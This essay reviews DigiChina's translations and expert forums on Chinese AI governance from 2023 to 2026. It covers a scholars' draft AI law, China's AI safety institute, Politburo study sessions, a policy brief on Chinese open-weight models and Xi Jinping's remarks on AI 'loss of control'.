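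The 73-article proposal would create a National AI Office to keep a "negative list" of risky products and services. A company would need a permit before developing or offering anything on the list. To get one, it would have to be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge. The office would normally have 45 days to decide. Providers of everything else would only have to file information within ten working days of launch. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, would have to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders. Fines for serious violations could reach 50 million yuan or 4 percent of the previous year's revenue, but companies with good compliance systems could escape punishment.

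The drafters did not say what would go on the negative list. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI and Mingli Shi both thought the effect on innovation would depend on its contents. Shi also doubted that a new office would be enough to stop regulators from fighting over AI, a problem known in Chinese as "nine dragons governing water". The privacy law had given the CAC a coordinating role, but supervision was still fragmented. She thought the new office would need real powers and the existing agencies would have to lose some of theirs.

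Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, thought some of the proposal's duties would fit into companies' existing privacy work, but that overlapping filings and assessments could be hard to manage. Qiheng Chen liked the clearer division of responsibility between those who develop a model and those who sell products based on it. He mainly criticized the drafters for making no special provision for open-source models, whose developers might not be able to afford continuing compliance.

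Jason Zhou thought the proposal's articles on foundation models and human control were further evidence that Chinese experts shared some of the international concern about the most advanced AI. Johanna Costigan, who later became DigiChina's editor-at-large, liked the proposal because it dealt with present problems, unlike the open letters in which Western business leaders had warned of catastrophe. The text fits Costigan's reading slightly better. It requires that people be able to take over from listed products running on their own, but that would be a sensible rule for a factory robot too, and none of the articles mentions human extinction or an AI escaping control.

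Webster explained why readers should not treat a scholars' draft law as a government bill. Scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into an official draft, which the National People's Congress then publishes for comment. Others have little influence. A government office asked scholars to work on a privacy law in the early 2000s, and they produced a draft in 2005, but the effort stalled for years. Little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

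The AI proposal was also plainly a first version. Its penalty for working without a permit cites Article 32, on answering questions from the public, instead of Article 24, which contains the ban. That error is in the Chinese text. The English translation introduced another by omitting the second paragraph of Article 64, on canceling a provider's registration. DigiChina had warned readers that it had not checked this guest translation for accuracy.

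Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou edited the translation for Concordia AI, with contributions from Creemers, Dorwart and Ben Murphy, who had edited CSET's 2019 white paper translation. Zhou and Dorwart were therefore commenting on a text they had helped translate.

### What followed

The scholars released version 2.0 in April 2024, which kept the negative list, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). A second group of legal scholars wrote a rival draft, which CSET translated. This draft, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare the two proposals, calling the first centralized and precautionary and the rival draft more flexible. Jason Zhou had called the first one "flexible and pragmatic"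 in 2023, before the rival draft existed.

Neither proposal is law. According to Geopolitechs (2024), the State Council's legislative plan for 2024 again listed a draft AI law as a "preparatory project", meaning it intended to send a bill to the legislature but had not yet done so. Regulators have continued to add detail through narrower measures. For example, SAMR issued a training-data standard in April 2025 that took effect that November. It has separate requirements for collecting, cleaning and using training data, which Article 7 covers only in general terms.

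## Expert commentary in 2025 and 2026

DigiChina now publishes far more commentary than translation. Between February 2025 and July 2026 it published at least seven pieces, none of them translations: four forums, an article, a lexicon entry and a policy brief. In 2023 it published full translations of the CAC's draft rules and the scholars' AI law, with a forum on each. The recent count may miss a translation or two, but the shift toward commentary is fairly clear. None of the six pieces featured on DigiChina's home page is a translation, though one is a guide that links to older translations.

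Publication has also slowed. DigiChina's newsletter archive has six issues from 2023 and two from 2024, though this is only a rough guide because the newsletter doesn't cover everything the project publishes.

The most direct comparison of the project's earlier and later work is its coverage of the first two study sessions on AI held by the Politburo, the group of senior leaders at the top of the Communist Party. After the first, in October 2018, DigiChina translated the official report. After the second, in April 2025, Ben Murphy of CSET translated the report, and DigiChina organized a forum based on that translation. CSET's translation cites DigiChina's 2018 text in a footnote.

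### China's AI safety institute

Britain and the United States launched the first two government AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and do technical research. Other governments followed, and an international network formed a year later with ten members, not including China.

DigiChina published *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* on 6 February 2025. In it, Caroline Meinhardt, a policy research manager at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and Webster reported that China finally seemed to have its own equivalent of an AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

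Meinhardt and Webster acknowledged that they had little information about CnAISDA. It had an English-only website with broken links, an entry on the official list of side events for that month's AI summit in Paris, an event registration page and a few mentions on Chinese social media. The website listed eight member institutions, including CAICT and Tsinghua University, and ten experts, but no director. Meinhardt and Webster concluded that CnAISDA was effectively a consortium of existing research bodies, and that China wanted to be included in international discussions. They couldn't establish whether the network's organisers had kept China out or China had been slow to set up an institute.

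They also noticed that the organisation's Chinese name, roughly the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name. Meinhardt and Webster were not surprised that one body had both jobs, since balancing development and security is among Xi Jinping's main themes.

The article has held up well. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean it had named as a possible leader, introduced CnAISDA in Paris as a collaborative network, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called CnAISDA's creation a pivotal moment but saw substantial challenges at home. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* similarly said that CnAISDA had leading experts but faced obstacles in gaining influence.

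### Eight readings of one summary

The Politburo held its second AI session on 25 April 2025. The fullest public account of Xi's speech there was a report by the state news agency, Xinhua, so the eight specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session were interpreting a summary of what he had said.

The commentators disagreed about how much of Xi's message was new. Xi had spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered this his most direct statement on AI safety so far and thought it signaled "imminent regulatory action". Toner was struck by how little the message had changed. The summary did not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The invited expert, Zheng Nanning, was an older-school machine learning researcher who worked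 on computer vision.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a position between the other two. They confirmed that the word "unprecedented" was new and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document. But party leaders had asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2018, and a 2021 ethics guideline had already described mechanisms similar to the warning and emergency systems that Xi now wanted. The agencies that write standards also already had detailed work plans, so a speech might not speed them up. This reading is the most convincing of the three because Wagner and Zhou checked the wording against earlier documents.

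Elsewhere the specialists read more into single phrases than the wording supported. Xi called AI a "global public good", a phrase consistent with all three of the interpretations they gave it. Singer thought the term came from a statement on AI safety that an international dialogue had issued in Venice in 2024. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, connected it with China's promises to developing countries, and the writer Kevin Neville connected it with China's wider diplomacy.

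The summary did not mention AGI, so China's position on it is harder to judge. Loke inferred that China hoped to win by adopting AI and was not racing towards AGI. Costigan thought officials were "tacitly supportive" of AGI if it was useful and reasonably safe. She relied partly on the phrase "paradigm shift", which Xi had used about scientific research and the party's newspaper had recently used in several senses. Loke had the better evidence, because the summary emphasized applications. Triolo focused on the passage about chips and basic software, which he read as a response to American export controls and the threat of falling behind.

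Webster added notes where contributors' translations differed from CSET's. For example, Loke referred to a "new whole-of-nation" approach, while CSET translated the same Chinese phrase as a "new structure for leveraging national capabilities". Loke's version sounds like a mobilization, and CSET's sounds like an administrative reform.

DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) examines Chinese terms for agentic AI. Some use *daili* (代理), meaning a representative, while others use *zhinengti* (智能体), an "intelligent entity", which puts more stress on the system's independence. CAICT has used both kinds in a single report. The October 2025 entry described regulation specific to agentic AI as nascent, which is already out of date. On 8 May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies issued what Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a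 separate subject.

### The brief on open-weight models

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief published with HAI on 16 December 2025, is DigiChina's longest recent work on AI. Its five authors included Webster and two Stanford computer scientists. They wanted to show that DeepSeek, the startup whose R1 model had shocked investors that January, was only one of more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open-weight models. Developers publish the trained parameters of such models, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

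They combined public data on downloads and test scores with the developers' own technical reports and picked four model families by hand to illustrate the range.

| Family | Developer | Parameters | Main strengths | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 0.6 to 235 billion | 119 languages, images and audio | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion, plus smaller versions | Mathematics and step-by-step reasoning | MIT |
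| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | Coding and use of software tools | Modified MIT |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 106 and 355 billion | General use | MIT |

All four licenses are permissive, though Moonshot requires very large commercial users to credit it. All four families also include "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or piece of text. Kimi K2, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters. This saves computing power, which matters to companies that cannot freely buy the best American chips.

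Meinhardt and colleagues gave adoption figures, mostly from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers. In September, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63 percent of new modified models were based on Chinese models. On a leaderboard where users vote on answers, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model.

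The 63 percent figure is the most striking and probably the easiest to misuse, because it counts new uploads in one month, and many modified models may have few users. The lead in downloads was small, and the two countries together had less than a third of the total. Meinhardt and colleagues warned that no single source can track models that people run on their own machines, and wrote that Chinese models "appear to be pulling ahead". The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated the 63 percent figure and wrote in its headline that China had captured the global lead.

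They traced official support for open source back to the AIDP, linking to DigiChina's translation, but found that DeepSeek had succeeded with little or no direct state help. Officials embraced DeepSeek afterwards, and by March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had built its models into their systems. The writers expected official support for open models to last for the time being, but thought a serious accident or security threat could end it quickly.

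The policy discussion covers four subjects:

- **Access and dependence.** Free models help poorer countries, but a country that runs one on a Chinese company's cloud service still depends on that company.
- **Governance.** Models can carry Chinese censorship abroad, and Chinese companies' apps can expose users' data. Running the model locally greatly reduces the second risk but not the first.
- **Safety.** The US government's testing center found DeepSeek's models 12 times more susceptible on average than comparable American ones to "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.
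- **Competition.** DeepSeek's success made Washington more willing to accept the risks of open models. In August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

Meinhardt and colleagues recommended collecting much better data on who uses which models and how, and keeping policy flexible until that data is available. They also wanted selective contact with Chinese laboratories and regulators on safety. Their caution follows from the evidence, since download counts don't show who controls the computers and services around a model.

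They had expected the leading models to change within months, and this happened. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It can take in a million tokens at once, about four times as many as K2. Fortune (2026) reported that K3 consistently ranked in the top three on the benchmarks Moonshot published, and that analysts had not expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027.

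Fortune reported that the five most-used models that week on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, came from the Chinese companies Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Only DeepSeek and Z.ai were among the four developers profiled in the brief. The profiles are therefore dated, but the brief's main argument, that China has many strong developers, looks better supported than it did in December.

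### The Five-Year Plan and the Beijing summit

In March 2026, China's government released its 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Triolo found that AI had gone from one priority among many to the organizing idea for much of industry, and that the drafters even wanted to "explore" AGI. Its inclusion is a reason to read less into the omission of AGI from the Politburo summary a year earlier.

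Murphy, CSET's translation manager, noted that the old plan had a single call to strengthen companies' role in innovation, while the new one has a chapter on it. He concluded that the gap between state laboratories and business was getting worse. The text shows that officials care more about the problem, but that may be because they had failed to fix it rather than because it had grown.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, picked out the term "trigger-based regulation", which means letting a technology develop and stepping in quickly when a definite risk appears. She thought China had already handled generative AI in much this way.

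A third forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, followed Donald Trump's visit to Beijing. Most of it concerns trade, chips and Taiwan, but Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described a change in Chinese thinking about AI risk. The American company Anthropic had given a limited release to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Lee said Chinese officials had at first suspected that it was hype or an excuse to deny China access, but had since begun to worry that such systems would leave Chinese networks exposed. Triolo wanted the two governments to discuss the most advanced models, including the risk of losing control of them.

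### "Loss of control" at the World AI Conference

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. It was his first in-person appearance there, and this time outsiders could study a speech instead of a summary. Three of the five contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference examined what he said about risk.

Two terms caused most of the discussion. The first is *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". In international work on AI safety, it usually means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Chinese officials had long asked for AI to be *kekong* (可控), "controllable", but that word can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The second term is *neisheng he yansheng fengxian* (内生和衍生风险), which the forum translates as "inherent and secondary risks". *Neisheng* literally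 means "arising from within" and *yansheng* means "derived", so the distinction is roughly between faults in the technology and harm from its use.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS knew of no earlier case in which Xi had mentioned loss of control specifically in connection with AI. He had mentioned it in January, but about future technologies in general. She thought the reference to inherent risks might show concern about flaws in the design of models. But she doubted that Chinese leaders were worried about alignment in the international safety community's sense of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published a day before the speech, suggested a broader idea of control, in which people keep their own judgment and power as they use AI more.

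Her caution is justified. An inherent risk could be a model pursuing a goal of its own, but it could also be bad training data or a software bug, and CAICT was writing about defective models in 2018. Lee offers another explanation, that Chinese officials were mainly worried about hacking. It is also not quite certain that "loss of control" was a new term for Xi, because, as Arcesati pointed out, his fullest earlier remarks on AI had reached the public only in summary.

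Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that leaders used to leave safety until the end or mention it in a list, but Xi gave the two kinds of risk a prominent place and asked for an early warning system. He had also discussed AI safety at some length at a science conference a few days earlier. Lu called this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She attributed it to the progress of Chinese models, saying that when they were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced AI as somebody else's problem.

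A topic's position in a speech is decent evidence of its priority, because officials draft these speeches with care, but it is much weaker evidence of motive. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still placed only modest requirements on the large models themselves. Her claim that the rhetoric shifted is well supported, but evidence of a shift in policy would have to come from rules, budgets or tests.

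Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China made the firmest prediction, that regulation would tighten, most likely through more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. She based this on Xi's call for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response. She also thought Xi had confirmed his support for open-source AI, partly because cheap Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

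Xi had asked for the same three things in April 2025, when Singer also took them as a sign of imminent action, so the wording alone is weak support for a forecast. Schaefer's case is stronger because regulators had issued their policy on agents in May and because more powerful open models are riskier to release. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, later reported signs that Beijing might introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) for open-weight models. If Zhang is right about trigger-based regulation, though, the timing may depend more on whether an accident happens than on what Xi says.

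Of the other two contributors, Costigan thought Xi was speaking mainly to developing countries, but doubted that Xi's respect for cultural diversity would extend to Taiwan's effort to build its own language model. Samm Sacks reported from the conference, where people were debating whether AI agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry ID numbers for life.

The forum quotes Xi in fragments and does not include a translation of the speech. The omission is a loss, particularly for Lu's argument, because readers cannot judge the position of a phrase without the surrounding text.

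### Other translators, and machines

DigiChina can leave more of the translating to others than it could in 2017. CSET publishes full translations with notes on difficult terms, including translations of technical standards that few general readers would look for. Its speed varies. Murphy's version of the Politburo report appeared within about ten days of the session, but CSET (2025) took 19 months to translate a draft standard on AI training data, from April 2024 to November 2025. By then the final standard was seven months old, but CSET had not found a public copy of its full text.

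Interpret: China, the platform at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also translated the Politburo report. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* has a short introduction on what such sessions are for. CSIS did the same for a November 2025 session on governing the internet. These translations help readers follow the leadership's messages over time, but they contain much less argument than a DigiChina forum.

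Concordia AI chooses material relevant to AI safety, and its newsletter mixes news with explanation. ChinAI is more personal, because the scholar Jeffrey Ding translates texts that interest him. Both are useful for finding material that a general project would miss. But a reader who relied only on Concordia AI might overestimate how much of Chinese AI policy is about safety.

DigiChina's advantage is that its forums publish conflicting views within days of an event, such as Toner's skepticism beside Singer's optimism, and contributors don't have to agree on a common position. Many contributors recur, with Triolo and Costigan each writing for three of the four recent forums. Some of the material is also available elsewhere. For instance, Schaefer's comment on Xi's speech was adapted from one in Trivium's newsletter.

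A bare English translation of a Chinese document is less valuable than it was in 2017, because anyone can now get a rough machine translation in minutes. Neither DigiChina nor Webster seems to have given this as the reason for the project's change. A staff of two and the growth of CSET and Interpret: China could explain it just as well. A forum also divides the writing among people who work for other organisations.

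Machine translation is least helpful with the problems that DigiChina's notes address. In 2018 the project translated one of the party's standard phrases as "secure, reliable, and controllable", but in the 2025 forum "secure" became "safe". Webster explained in a note that the Chinese word, *anquan*, had not changed. A machine translation could correctly use either word, but it would not usually include such a note.
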